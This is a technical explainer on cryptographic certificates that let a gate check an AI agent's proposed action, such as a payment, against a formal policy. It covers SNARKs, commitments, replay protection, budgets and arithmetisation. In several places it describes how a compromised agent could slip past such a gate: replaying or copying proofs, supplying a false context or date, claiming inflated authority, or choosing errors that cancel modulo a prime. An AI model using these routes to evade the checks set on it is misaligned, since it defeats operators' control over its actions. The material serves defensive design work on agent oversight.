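# Short cryptographic proofs that an AI agent's action satisfies an agreed policy

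## What a certificate for an agent's action claims

A cryptographic certificate for an AI agent's action is a short piece of data that travels with the action and lets the receiving system confirm that the action satisfies a formally stated policy. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out operations such as booking flights, approving invoices or deploying code, as well as writing text. An action is a specific operation that the agent proposes, including all its details. A second program, the gate, checks the certificate and then allows or refuses the action, without re-running the agent or inspecting its internals. Somebody must first have written the policy as a predicate, a formal condition that is either true or false of an action and its data.

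Suppose a company's purchasing agent proposes to pay a supplier 12 for three line items of 5, 4 and 3. The company would rather keep the item amounts private because they show what it pays for each product. An outside payment service runs the gate that allows or blocks the payment. The agreed policy requires each item to be at most 7 and the items to add up to the stated total. This example is too small to need cryptography, but a realistic payment would have thousands of line items.

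### Sender, computation, action

The usual tool for deciding whether to accept a message is the digital signature, which shows that the sender held a certain secret key. A signature on the payment order identifies who sent it but doesn't show that the order is a good one. Necula raised this problem in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) for software from untrusted sources, noting that relying on a trusted author is weak because even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. Likewise, if the purchasing agent misreads an invoice, or a stranger's email steers it into a bad purchase, its signature on the order is still valid.

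A proof of the agent's run would show that a particular model produced the order from a particular input. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a lighter variant, in which someone replays the model on the recorded input and a proof then shows that the recorded and replayed outputs match above a fixed threshold, without revealing either text. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) contrasts its own design with one that allows a tool call only with a proof that an isolated judge model ran correctly. Such proofs are good evidence against tampering, but they do not show whether the payment is within policy, because a model can run exactly as its makers built it and still propose, or approve, items of 9, 2 and 1.

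The certificates covered here concern the action itself, stating that these items and this total satisfy the predicate. This claim is independent of the other two, since a hijacked agent could send a compliant payment and a faithful, properly signed agent could send one that breaks the policy. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) argues that the receiving system should accept an action because of checkable evidence that it is correct, whatever its origin.

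A certificate also covers only what the gate checks before the action happens. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) separates evidence that a request satisfies a policy from evidence of what ran afterwards, and from the audit trail used to reconstruct events later. If the gate approved a payment of 12 and the payment service then sent 120 by mistake, the certificate would still be valid.

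### The definitions, on a payment of 12

The statement, x, is the public data that the proof is about. For now, x is "three lines, total 12". The witness, w, is the supporting data that makes the predicate true, here (5, 4, 3), and the prover may keep it secret. The relation, R, is the set of pairs of statement and witness that satisfy the predicate, and R(x, w) = 1 means that the pair (x, w) is in that set. The list (9, 2, 1) is not a witness for this statement because 9 is over the limit, and (5, 4, 2) is not one because it adds up to 11.

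The prover takes x and w and makes a proof. The gate, which cryptographers call the verifier, takes x and the proof and accepts or rejects. *The Hunting of the SNARK* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2017) formally defines what the two programs together must guarantee.

Completeness means that whenever R(x, w) = 1, an honestly made proof passes. In their definition it passes with probability 1, so the company never has a compliant payment rejected because an honestly made proof failed by chance.

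Soundness means that no prover with feasible computing power can get the gate to accept a false statement, except with negligible probability. For example, "three lines, total 22" is false and has no witness, because three lines of at most 7 cannot add up to more than 21. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter k, the number that sets the strength of the system. An agent chooses its own payments, perhaps after studying every public parameter of the proof system, so the gate needs the stronger form that Bitansky and colleagues call adaptive soundness, where the cheating prover may pick its false statement after seeing those parameters.

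Cryptographers call this kind of certificate an "argument" rather than a "proof" because its guarantee holds only against provers with feasible computing power. In *Computationally Sound Proofs*, Micali (2000) writes that false statements either have no such proofs or have proofs that are practically impossible to find. Short proofs seem to require this weaker guarantee. Bitansky and colleagues note that if soundness had to hold against provers of unlimited power, any real saving for the verifier would have consequences in complexity theory that researchers consider unlikely. So a string that would get the payment of 22 through the gate may well exist, and the security depends on nobody being able to find it.

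Plain soundness guarantees little about the payment of 12. The statement "there are three items, each at most 7, that add up to 12" is true whatever the invoice contains, so an agent whose real items are 9, 2 and 1 could prove it using 4, 4 and 4. The statement therefore has to include a commitment to the real items, a short value c that fixes them so that nobody can swap them later. c can be thought of as a cryptographic hash of the list. The relation then requires w to match c as well as satisfy the limit and the sum.

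A proof that shows only that a matching list exists is still too weak. A hash maps long lists to short values, and with thousands of lines there are so many compliant lists that one of them almost certainly has the same hash as the real list, even when the real list breaks the policy. The gate therefore needs knowledge soundness, which means that whoever makes an accepted proof must hold a valid witness.

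The standard definition of what it means for a program to "hold" a witness uses a second program called an extractor. For every feasible prover there must be a feasible extractor that, on the same inputs, outputs a valid witness whenever the proof passes, again except with negligible probability. The extractor only has to exist, and nobody runs it at the gate. Suppose the agent committed to (9, 2, 1) and still produced a proof that passed. The extractor would output a compliant list with the same hash c, giving two different lists with one hash, which a good hash function makes infeasible to find. So the items in the proof are the items in the commitment. Bitansky and colleagues make the same argument about a client who keeps only the hash of a large database and asks an untrusted worker to compute something from it. Knowledge soundness does not establish that the committed items are also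 the ones on the supplier's invoice.

Let t be the time it takes to check the relation directly, given the witness. An argument is succinct if the length of the proof and the gate's checking time both stay below a fixed polynomial in the length of the statement (including the description of the relation), the logarithm of t, and k. Doubling the number of lines roughly doubles t but adds only about one to its base-2 logarithm. The gate still has to read the statement, so listing every line there would lose the saving. Avoiding this is a second use for the commitment, which stays short however long the list is. A succinct argument that consists of a single message and has knowledge soundness is a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge).

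Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about the witness beyond the truth of the statement. The payment service finds out that a total of 12 complies and gets no further information about the 5, the 4 and the 3. (A bare hash would spoil this, since the service could hash every triple of small numbers until one matched. A commitment that has to hide its contents therefore mixes in a random value.)

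A short proof can still reveal private information. A proof too short to contain thousands of prices can still contain one of them. Bitansky and colleagues warn that a SNARK may leak secret information, and they construct a zero-knowledge SNARK by combining a SNARK with a separate zero-knowledge proof. Even a zero-knowledge proof doesn't hide what follows from the statement itself. If the total were 21, anyone who knew the policy could work out that all three items were 7.

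### Who does what

The agent supplies the action (a payment of 12) and the witness (the list of items). An ordinary program then makes the proof and the gate checks it, so the language model does no cryptography. In Gabbay's description, the policy's author must already have fixed the predicate, and a compiler must have translated it into equations that a proof system can handle.

The prover can run on the agent's own hardware, and the gate does not have to trust it, because soundness holds against every feasible prover, including one that an attacker has rewritten. If the model invents an item and the list no longer adds up, the prover has no valid witness and the payment stops. A faulty prover can still harm the company by causing compliant payments to be refused or by leaking the private items, which it handles unencrypted.

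A similar division of labour is possible without cryptography. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), the model proposes an action with its arguments. A small deterministic runtime, with conditions written in the proof assistant Lean, then checks a precondition, executes the action, checks a postcondition and issues a certificate. The runtime blocks the agent at the first unsafe step. This suits an operator whose checker can see all the relevant data. The cryptographic version is worth using when the checker is not allowed to see the data, or when there is too much of it to check.

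### Where the idea comes from

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee described how an operating system can accept code from an untrusted party by checking a proof attached to it. They called this proof-carrying code, and a 1997 paper by Necula applied it to extensions of a programming language's run-time system. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the programmer attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it. The recipient checks the proof with a simple validator, which needs no cryptography or outside party, and can then run the code any number of times without further checks. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, validation usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is also safe.

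Gabbay presents his proposal as a cryptographic analogue of Necula's proof-carrying code, but the differences matter for agents. Necula's validator works on the code itself, so the recipient must have the code, and someone must be able to prove things about it. An action certificate puts no restriction on how the agent works inside, but it covers only one action. A safety proof for a program holds for all its future runs, while the certificate for the payment of 12 can't be used for tomorrow's payment.

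The cryptography has a separate history, which began in 1985 when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, introduced interactive proofs. In these, a verifier puts random questions to a prover it does not trust. The paper by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also introduced zero knowledge. In 1992 Joe Kilian showed how to make such an exchange succinct. His prover writes out a long, redundant proof that a verifier can check by reading a few random places. The prover commits to the whole proof, then reveals only the places the verifier asks for.

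Kilian's protocol takes four messages. Micali reduced this to one by having an idealised hash function, rather than the verifier, choose the questions, and concluded that every computation has a short certificate of its correctness. Needing only one message makes the method usable at a gate, since an agent can attach a proof to a payment order without having to answer questions afterwards.

In *Arithmetisation of computation via polynomial semantics for first-order logic*, Gabbay (2024) worked out how to turn logical formulas into polynomials, and in June 2026 he proposed using that translation to certify agents' actions. The idea of proving that agents comply with a policy predates his proposal, and *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* credits it to a system called Aegis. That paper also cites the shielded transactions of the cryptocurrency Zcash as evidence that the underlying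 cryptography works at scale outside agent systems. Gabbay contributed a general method that starts from a formula in first-order logic and does not depend on any one proof system.

### Gabbay's claim and its conditions

The central claim is a conditional one, and Gabbay calls it a provisional roadmap. Suppose that somebody can express the policy as a logical predicate. Suppose also that a trusted chain of compilation maps this predicate to an algebraic relation and preserves its meaning, so that the result is zero when the predicate holds and positive when it fails. Then any sound succinct argument for that relation yields a succinct certificate that the supplied witness data satisfy the predicate. (Gabbay marks satisfaction with R = 0 where the notation above has R(x, w) = 1, which is only a difference of convention.)

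The conclusion follows almost immediately from the conditions, so the difficulty is all in meeting them. "Each item is at most 7" is already a predicate, but "buy only what the team reasonably needs" must first be replaced with a test that a program can decide. If a compiler kept the condition on the sum but dropped the limit on each item, the prover could make certificates for 9, 2 and 1 that pass every cryptographic check. If the argument system is unsound, even a perfect policy and a perfect compiler give no protection.

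Gabbay asks for a sound argument and formally states that the proof establishes that some witness exists, but his conclusion is about the supplied witness data. For the payment of 12, such a proof would show that some three items would comply, not that the three supplied items do. The recipe therefore needs knowledge soundness and a commitment to the items.

The 2026 paper gives a short proof that the translation into polynomials preserves truth. It leaves open how to write and audit predicates, how to verify or test the compiler, how to choose the proof system and its parameters, and what resources proving would require.

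## Tying the proof to one action, one policy and one moment

A proof is a string of bytes, so anyone who sees it can copy it. Suppose the certificate for the payment of 12 showed only that three compliant items add up to 12. A thief could attach it to a payment of 12 to a different account, another agent could send it as its own, and the supplier could send it again tomorrow. To prevent this, the statement being proved must include everything that has to stay fixed, including the payee, the agent, the policy version and the time. The gate checks the proof against that whole statement.

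### The certificate as a data object

Gabbay writes the certificate as a tuple with six parts:

Cert = (policyID, action, pub, vk, paramsHash, π)

The policyID identifies the predicate and the version of the compiler that translated it. The action is the order to pay the supplier 12, and pub is any other public data that the check needs, such as the commitment to the items. The gate uses the verifier key, vk, to check proofs of this relation, and paramsHash identifies the settings of the proof system. The last part, π, is the proof.

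Gabbay describes the gate's own work briefly: it checks π with the approved verifier key and rejects the action if the check fails. In practice a gate has several other things to do around that check, in roughly this order:

1. Find policyID on its own list of approved policies and confirm that this policy applies to this kind of action.
2. Compare vk and paramsHash with the values on its list for that policy.
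3. Build the statement itself, from the action that it is about to run and the public data.
4. Confirm that the certificate is recent and that nobody has used it before.
5. Check π against the statement with vk.
6. Record the certificate as used and run the action.

Steps 1 and 2 matter because the prover fills in the whole certificate. A proof for the predicate "every payment is allowed" is valid under that predicate's verifier key, so a gate that used whatever key came with the certificate would let every payment through. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* addresses this with a registry where a governance team signs every predicate. Without these signatures, a compromised agent could register a spending cap of 2³¹ and then comply with it. The gateway checks the signature when someone publishes a predicate and every time it reads one.

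An agent may also have several approved policies to choose from. In *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, the policy engine approves an action if any of the agent's active policies permits it. A loose emergency policy therefore also loosens the limits on everyday spending, unless its own conditions restrict when it applies. The protocol's designers chose this rule deliberately, and they require a human to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions.

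### Agent, request, context and policy

Gabbay's tuple has no separate field for the agent, the time or a serial number, although pub has room for all of them. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández define a fuller statement:

x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t)

Here id is a public commitment to the agent's secret key, h_q is a hash of the request, h_c is a hash of the context, and pid is a hash of the policy's code and version number. The last two fields are a nonce n, a number used only once, and a time t. The witness contains the secret key, the full request and context, and any private attributes of the agent that the policy depends on. The relation holds exactly when four conditions are all met, and leaving out any one allows a different kind of misuse.

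The principal condition requires the key in the witness to match id. Without this condition, one agent could use another's proof. For example, if the policy let the purchasing agent spend 12 and the travel agent nothing, the travel agent could copy the purchasing agent's proof and put its own id on it.

The request condition requires the request in the witness to hash to h_q. A request includes the tool, the operation, the resource and the arguments, so here it includes the payee and the amount. Without this condition, the proof shows only that the agent knows of some compliant payment, and a hijacked agent could use that proof to send 12 to a stranger. The gate also has to compute h_q from the order it receives. If it accepts the hash in the certificate instead, the proof may be about a different payment from the one in the order.

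The context condition does the same for the circumstances that the policy depends on. Suppose the policy waives a manager's approval in the test system but not in the live one. Without the context condition, an agent could make a proof in the test system and use it in the live one. Hashing the context stops anyone from swapping it later, but it doesn't ensure that the context was accurate in the first place. The gate needs to get h_c from its own records or another trusted source, because an agent that supplies its own context could falsely claim to be in the test system.

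The policy condition requires the predicate to be true of the attributes, the request and the context. Without it, the proof shows only who is asking for what, which a signature could show with less computation. The statement also has to include pid, so that a proof made when the limit per item was 7 fails after the company lowers the limit to 5. The compiled relation must also evaluate the policy that pid identifies, not just include pid as a label.

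Under these conditions, nothing in the relation connects the private attributes to anything outside the witness, so an agent could falsely claim a spending authority of a million. To prevent this, the policy itself would have to require something like a manager's signature on the attributes.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández's prototype implements only part of the relation. Its statement contains id, n, t and a hash of a whole plan of actions, but no policy identifier or context hash. A single policy is built into the circuit (the compiled form of the relation), so in effect the verifier key identifies the policy. Using one proof per plan reduces the number of proofs, but leaves more time for the agent's actions to drift from what the gate authorised.

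The relation also covers only one agent and one gate. If the purchasing agent hands a task to a second agent, the second agent's proof shows that its own request is compliant, but not that the first agent was entitled to hand the task over. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest a further condition that the scope of authority cannot grow at any step, but leave its formal treatment to future work.

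### Canonical encoding

A hash function works on bytes, so the agent and the gate must turn a payment order into bytes in exactly the same way, and different orders must produce different bytes. If they wrote just the payee's name followed by the amount, a payment of 12 to "Shop" and a payment of 2 to "Shop1" would both become "Shop12", and one proof would cover both. A less dangerous mistake is to write the same order in two ways. If the agent writes "12" and the gate writes "12.00", the hashes differ and the gate refuses a good payment.

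Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández require a canonical encoding, a fixed rule that gives each request exactly one string of bytes. They also use separate hash functions, or one function with separate labels, for requests, contexts and policies, so that a hash of a request, for example, cannot be used as a hash of a policy.

Contexts are harder to encode because they vary in length, while a compiled relation has a fixed size. The two authors suggest either padding every context to the same length or using a hash that processes its input block by block, which adds work for each block, but they have implemented neither.

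### Why the gate needs a memory

Even with all of these fields in place, the supplier can send the company's certificate a second time, and the proof will still be valid because the agent, the payment and the policy are the same. Better cryptography in the proof can't change this, because checking a proof is a calculation on fixed data and gives the same answer each time. The gate can refuse the second copy only if it keeps a record of the first.

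In the design of Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, the gate keeps a set N of used nonces. It accepts a certificate only if the proof passes, n is not in N, and t lies between two bounds, t_min and t_max, that the gate sets. It then adds n to N. Both n and t have to be part of the statement being proved. Otherwise, someone who stole a certificate could replace the old nonce with a new one and the proof would still pass.

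The time window limits how long a stolen certificate is useful and how many nonces the gate must store. Once t falls outside the window, the gate can reject the certificate based on its age alone, so it can delete the nonce. Without a window, it would have to keep every nonce forever.

The gate must check that a nonce is unused and record it in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of a certificate arrive together, the gate could accept both. It should also record a nonce only when the proof passes, because an attacker could otherwise use up an honest agent's nonce by sending it with an invalid proof.

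In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, the gateway issues the nonces itself, so an agent cannot normally prepare proofs in advance. This requires an extra exchange of messages before each action, which loses some of the convenience of a one-message proof. The prototype rejected valid proofs when the tester replayed them under a different nonce, under a different policy version and against a different order. It also refuses by default any governed action that arrives without a proof. This matters as much as the nonces do, because an attacker would not need to replay a proof if the gateway let the payment through without one.

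Replay protection therefore depends on the gate. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández note that a compromised gate removes this protection, though the proofs still bind the agent, the request and the policy. This is true of the proofs, but it helps little in practice because a compromised gate can run payments without checking any proof.

### The fields in a draft standard

*ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026) proposes a standard format for certificates of this kind on the Ethereum blockchain. It is a draft from July 2026 and depends on two other proposals that are not final either. An organisation called a policy domain checks agents' actions against its own secret rules, much as a card network applies fraud rules that it doesn't publish. The domain proves that an action passed, and a program on the blockchain, called the guard, acts as the gate. Here the action is public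 and the policy is secret, which is the reverse of the payment of 12.

| What stays fixed | Gabbay | Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | Fatonie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | no separate field | id | agent number |
| Action | action | h_q | action commitment |
| Policy | policyID | pid | domain and policy root |
| Context | no separate field | h_c | no field |
| Who may submit it | no separate field | no field | executor |
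| Single use | no separate field | n | nullifier |
| Time | no separate field | t | expiry |
| Result | no field | no field | decision and reason |

The executor field specifies the only address that may use the certificate. A transaction on Ethereum waits in public view before it takes effect, so without this field anyone could copy the certificate and submit it first. The executor can sign a permission for somebody else to submit it, but this does not change the action.

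The action commitment is a hash of the blockchain's number, the domain, the agent, the target address, the amount, the instructions to the target, and a counter that rises with each of the agent's actions. The guard must compute it from the action it is about to execute and may not take it from the caller. Including the blockchain's number prevents the same certificate from working on another chain, and including the domain prevents it from working under another organisation's rules. The counter distinguishes two otherwise identical payments.

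The nullifier is a single-use number that the guard stores after accepting the certificate. The proof must show that the nullifier was computed from the domain, the agent, the action and the counter by a fixed formula. If the domain could choose the nullifier freely, it could issue many for one action, and each would look new to the guard.

The guard makes nine checks in a fixed order. It confirms that the decision and the stated reason agree, that the agent exists (if the domain uses a registry of agents), that the domain is active and that the decision is "allow". It then checks the executor, the expiry time, the nullifier, the age of the policy and finally the proof. The developers' tests of the guard used a stand-in for the proof verifier, so they cover the order of the checks but not the cryptography.

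A nonce does not stop an agent from acting under outdated rules. When the domain changes its rules, copies of the policy root on other blockchains take time to update, so the guard accepts the old root for a set number of seconds. During that period, agents can still make payments that the new rules forbid. A period of zero would make certificates unusable whenever a copy was out of date. Similarly, a long expiry time lets agents keep working when the domain's servers are down, but it also keeps withdrawn permissions usable. In an emergency, the domain can revoke everything at once, which stops all of its agents rather than disabling a single rule.

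### When a witness always exists

A long invoice almost certainly has the same hash as some compliant list, so the gate needs knowledge soundness, which means that the prover must know a compliant list with that hash, not just that one exists. If the commitment hides its contents perfectly, a compliant alternative always exists, even when the contents are a single number.

The standard example is the Pedersen commitment, which *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* uses to hide amounts. The commitment uses two public elements, G and H, of a group, which is a set whose elements add much as numbers do. To commit to a value v, the agent picks a random r and publishes C = vG + rH.

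A toy version uses whole numbers modulo 101, with G = 1 and H = 5. An agent that wants to spend 20 picks r = 3 and publishes 20 + 5 × 3 = 35. But 12 + 5 × 45 = 237, which also leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 101, so 35 is a commitment to 12 as well. For every value from 0 to 100, exactly one r gives 35, so the number 35 contains no information about which value the agent chose.

Suppose the policy sets a limit of 12. The claim "some v of at most 12 and some r satisfy C = vG + rH" is true of a commitment to 35, as it is of every other commitment. Plain soundness only guards against proofs of false claims, so it gives the gate no protection here.

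The agent that committed to 20 cannot find the second opening in a real group, even though one exists. Anyone with two openings of the same commitment, (v, r) and (v′, r′), could calculate the number h for which H = hG:

h = (v − v′) / (r′ − r)

In the toy version this is 8/42, which equals 5 modulo 101. Real systems use groups where finding h is infeasible, so an agent that committed to 20 can open the commitment only to 20.

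If the proof system has knowledge soundness, an accepted proof from that agent would yield a second opening, to some value of at most 12. The two openings together would reveal h. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* therefore frames the claim as a proof that the prover knows v and r.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also describe their certificate as a proof of knowledge, but their definition of soundness is weaker. An attacker breaks it only by getting a proof accepted for a statement that has no witness. Their general identity commitment is of the Pedersen type, so every id has some key that fits it, and if requests can be long, almost every h_q has some compliant request that fits it. There may therefore be almost no statements without a witness, so a system could meet the definition and still accept a proof for a forbidden payment.

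Their arguments for the other properties are, as they state, informal sketches, and most rely on plain soundness. For example, they argue that one agent cannot use another's proof because a proof accepted under both identities would contradict soundness. But if both agents are entitled to make the payment, both statements are true, so there is no contradiction. Here too the protection comes from knowledge soundness, because whoever gets a proof accepted under an agent's identity must hold that agent's secret key. This guarantee must also hold against attackers who have seen the agent's earlier proofs, which requires a stronger property called simulation extractability. The prototype's proof system does have knowledge soundness, so it is mainly the definitions that need repair.

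### Limits that span many payments

Companies also limit total spending. Suppose the policy allows the agent to spend 12 a day and the agent has spent nothing today. It prepares two orders of 12 with different nonces, and proves for each that 0 + 12 is at most 12. Both proofs are valid and both nonces are new, so a gate that checks only the proof and the nonce pays out 24.

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this failure stale authorization, meaning that a system acts on a permission after the facts behind it have changed. In their example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits, and two agents each transfer 1 more. The transfers have no account in common, so a check for conflicting account changes finds no conflict, yet the total reaches 11. Human approval lengthens the gap between the check and the action, since other payments may use up the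 budget while a manager is deciding. Peng and Wu require every outcome to match one in which the actions happened one at a time, each checked against the state just before it took effect.

Small losses can add up in the same way. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), a system for agents that trade on a blockchain, caps the unexplained loss from each batch of transactions at a fraction of the value going out plus a small fixed amount. It separately caps the loss over the whole session. Without the second cap, an agent could lose one per cent a hundred times while every batch stayed within policy. A "budget" field doesn't always provide this protection. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for delegating authority between agents, the budget in a token is a ceiling for that token alone, and the surrounding system has to add up the spending.

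If the gate can see the amounts, it can keep the running total itself, and this part of the policy needs no proof. If the amounts are private, it can store a commitment to the total instead:

1. At the start of the day the gate stores S₀, a commitment to a total of 0.
2. The agent sends its payment of 12 with S₁, a commitment to the new total. The statement contains S₀, S₁ and the usual fields. The agent proves that it knows a total s inside S₀ and a total s′ inside S₁, that s′ = s + a, where a is the amount of this payment, that a is not negative, and that s′ is at most 12.
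3. The gate confirms that S₀ is the commitment it has stored, checks the proof, makes the payment and replaces S₀ with S₁.
4. The second order also refers to S₀. Its proof is still valid, but the gate now has S₁ and refuses it. To try again from S₁, the agent would have to prove that 12 + 12 is at most 12.

Requiring a to be non-negative stops an agent from submitting a "payment" of −12 to bring the total back to 0. Knowledge soundness is also essential because, with perfectly hiding commitments, S₁ also has an opening to 0, so proving only that some earlier total would fit the limit establishes nothing. The state must also include the date so that the total can return to 0 at midnight. The date should come from a clock that the gate trusts, because an agent that supplied its own date could start a new day whenever it reached the limit.

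Pedersen commitments simplify the update because adding two of them gives a commitment to the sum of their values. For example, a commitment to 5 plus a commitment to 7 is a commitment to 12. The gate can therefore calculate the new state from the old state and a commitment to the amount. The agent then only has to prove that the amount is not negative and that the new total is within the limit.

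This repair forces payments to queue. If two agents share a limit and both make proofs from S₀, one of them has to start again from S₁. They also have to share private data, because both need the total inside the latest commitment and that commitment's random value. Peng and Wu point out that a single lock on the whole system would be correct but would hold up unrelated actions, so they recommend protecting only the state that each action depends on. In the example, the company could give each agent its own allowance of 6 and its own chain of commitments. It could also combine several payments into one proof, which again relies on knowledge soundness, as Bitansky and colleagues note.

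A limit on the number of actions is simpler to enforce. *MAGIQ* (2026) limits the messages between two agents with a chain of hashes. One agent starts from a secret seed and hashes it repeatedly, and its user signs the final value. With each message, the agent reveals the value one step further back in the chain. The other agent checks it with a single hash and counts down from the limit. The seed depends on the session and on both agents, so the chain can't be used in another session or between other agents.

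All of these methods assume that the gate's record matches the payments made. If the gate stores S₁ and the payment then fails, the company loses its allowance for the day. If the payment goes through and the gate crashes before storing S₁, the second order of 12 will pass. Ethereum avoids this because a transaction takes effect as a whole or not at all. In the example code for *ERC-8354*, a failed action also undoes the record that the certificate was used.

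An ordinary payment service shares no such transaction with the gate, so the gate has to reserve money in advance. The budget tracker in *AESP* counts outstanding reservations towards its daily, weekly and monthly totals. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a gate with a ledger of payment instructions, such as single-use virtual cards, each with its own spending limit. Every limit the provider issues must have an entry in the ledger, so the gate can keep the total within budget without knowing a merchant's final charge. This works only if the provider enforces the limits, including for fees and retries. If it lets a merchant take 15 from a card with a limit of 12, the ledger will undercount the spending by 3.

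## Turning a policy into equations

Proof systems work on equations between numbers, so someone must translate a policy rule such as "each item is at most 7" into equations before anyone can prove that a payment complies with it. Cryptographers call this translation arithmetisation. The certificate then shows that the equations are satisfied.

Gabbay's translation is a good place to start because it is short enough to check by hand. It uses ordinary whole numbers, but most proof systems use a different arithmetic in which one of his rules fails.

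### Zero for true

Gabbay starts from first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements built with "and", "or", "not" and "for all". Each condition becomes a number, zero if the condition is true and positive if it is false. Command-line programs use the same convention, returning 0 for success and a positive code for failure.

| Condition | Number |
|---|---|
| s = t | (s − t)² |
| A and B | A + B |
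| A or B | A × B |
| A holds for every column of a table | the sum of A over the columns |
| every entry in a row lies within given limits | 0 if so, 1 if not |

Squares are never negative, and adding or multiplying non-negative numbers cannot produce a negative one, so every number on the right is at least zero. The rules for "and" and "or" then take one line each to prove:

- A + B = 0 exactly when A = 0 and B = 0, because neither number can be negative and so they cannot cancel.
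- A × B = 0 exactly when A = 0 or B = 0, because a product of non-zero numbers is never zero.

Without the square in the rule for equality, a total that was 1 too high could cancel a tax charge that was 1 too low. There is no separate rule for "not", but Gabbay shows that the rest of the language can express it.

The data are stored in tables of whole numbers, and each row becomes a polynomial in the position X. For example, the row 5, 4, 3 becomes 6 − X, which equals 5 at X = 1, 4 at X = 2 and 3 at X = 3. For any row of n numbers, exactly one polynomial of degree at most n − 1 fits. These polynomials later let a gate check a very long table by testing it at very few points.

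### The payment of 12 as a formula

Write i₁, i₂ and i₃ for the three items. The purchasing policy becomes

range(i) + (i₁ + i₂ + i₃ − 12)²

where range(i) is 0 if every item lies between 0 and 7, and 1 otherwise. The real items, 5, 4 and 3, give 0 + 0, so the payment complies. The list 9, 2, 1 gives 1 + 0 and the list 5, 4, 2 gives 0 + 1, so both fail. The size of a positive result has no meaning.

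The company's written policy has no lower limit of 0. "At most 7" permits an item of −2, and items of 7, 7 and −2 add up to 12. The company may want to allow credit notes, or it may never have thought of them, but the formula has to either allow or exclude negative items.

The relation also requires the items to match the commitment c, so the compiler has to turn a hash function into equations too. For a policy this small, nearly all the equations come from the hash.

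### Recording a calculation in a table

A formula with three additions works for three items, but not for an invoice whose length can vary or for a calculation that repeats a step many times. Gabbay handles repetition by giving each step its own column and adding a row of pointers that link each step to the one before it.

His example is raising a number to a power. Suppose a late fee starts at 1 and doubles every week, so that after b weeks it is 2ᵇ. Two rules define powers: a⁰ = 1, and aᵇ⁺¹ = a × aᵇ. This table records the fee after two weeks:

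| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Result | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Pointer | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Every column must satisfy one of two conditions. Either the exponent is 0 and the result is 1, or the pointer leads to a column with the same base and an exponent one lower, and the result is the base times that column's result. Column 3 fails the first condition, with a value of 2² + 3² = 13, but satisfies the second, with a value of 0. Multiplying the two values expresses the "or", and here the product is 0. If the agent changed column 3's result from 4 to 5, the values would be 20 and 1, and the whole table would fail because their product is 20.

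The pointers must also lie between 1 and the number of columns, so a table can contain correct values and still fail. Gabbay gives the example of a single column with base 2, exponent 2, result 4 and pointer 2. Although 2² = 4, there is no column 2, so nothing in the table supports the result. In another of his examples, all three steps are present but the pointer in the base-case column is 0. Nothing uses that pointer, but the range check covers the whole row, so the table fails until the prover changes the 0 to a number from 1 to 3. An honest prover can always make such repairs, so the rule adds little work.

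Without the range check on the pointers, the agent could prove false statements, because a polynomial has a value everywhere, including outside the table. Suppose the agent adds up the items 5, 4 and 3 with a row of running totals, where each total should be the previous one plus the new item. It writes 10, 14 and 17. The polynomial through those three numbers equals 5 at position 0. If the first column may point to "column 0", its total passes the check, since 5 + 5 = 10, and the agent has proved that 5, 4 and 3 add up to 17. With the range check, the first column has no earlier column to point to, so its total must be the first item itself.

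The table only has to record a correct calculation, which the prover can find by any method. In his 2024 paper, Gabbay illustrates this with square roots, where the prover has to find the root but the equations only have to square it to check the answer. The choice of definition still affects the size of the table. Computing 2¹⁰⁰ by repeated doubling takes 101 columns. Gabbay also gives the usual shortcut of squaring the result for half the exponent, which reduces the table to 8 columns.

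### What changes in a finite field

Most proof systems calculate in a finite field, usually the numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some large prime p. After every addition or multiplication, the system keeps only the remainder after dividing by p. This stops numbers from growing without limit and allows division by anything except 0. Many systems use primes with more than 70 digits. With p = 101, as in the toy commitments above, 100 + 1 = 0, so 100 is the same as −1.

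Gabbay's rule for "and" fails in this arithmetic. Suppose the policy requires the stated total to match the items and the stated number of lines to match the invoice. The items are 5, 4 and 3, but the agent states a total of 22 and a line count of 4. The errors are 10 and 1, and their squares add up to 100 + 1 = 101, which counts as zero. The formula therefore gives the value for "true" even though both conditions are false.

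A larger prime does not solve this by itself. The trick works because 10² is −1 modulo 101, and every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a number whose square is −1. Many primes used in proof systems are of this kind, and the number is easy to find. The sum of squares is safe only if something else keeps the errors small enough that the sum stays below p.

Gabbay acknowledges in the 2024 paper that the rule fails in a finite field. He proposes doing the translation in ordinary arithmetic, then checking the finished polynomial equation modulo a large prime that the verifier chooses after the prover has computed its table. Choosing the prime at that stage can give protection. The sum 10² + 1² is not zero in ordinary arithmetic, and 101 is the only prime that divides it, so almost any other choice would expose the agent. However, the prover must commit to its whole numbers before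 it learns the prime, or it can look for new errors that cancel. Gabbay's sketch does not include this commitment, and in many deployed systems the prime is public from the start.

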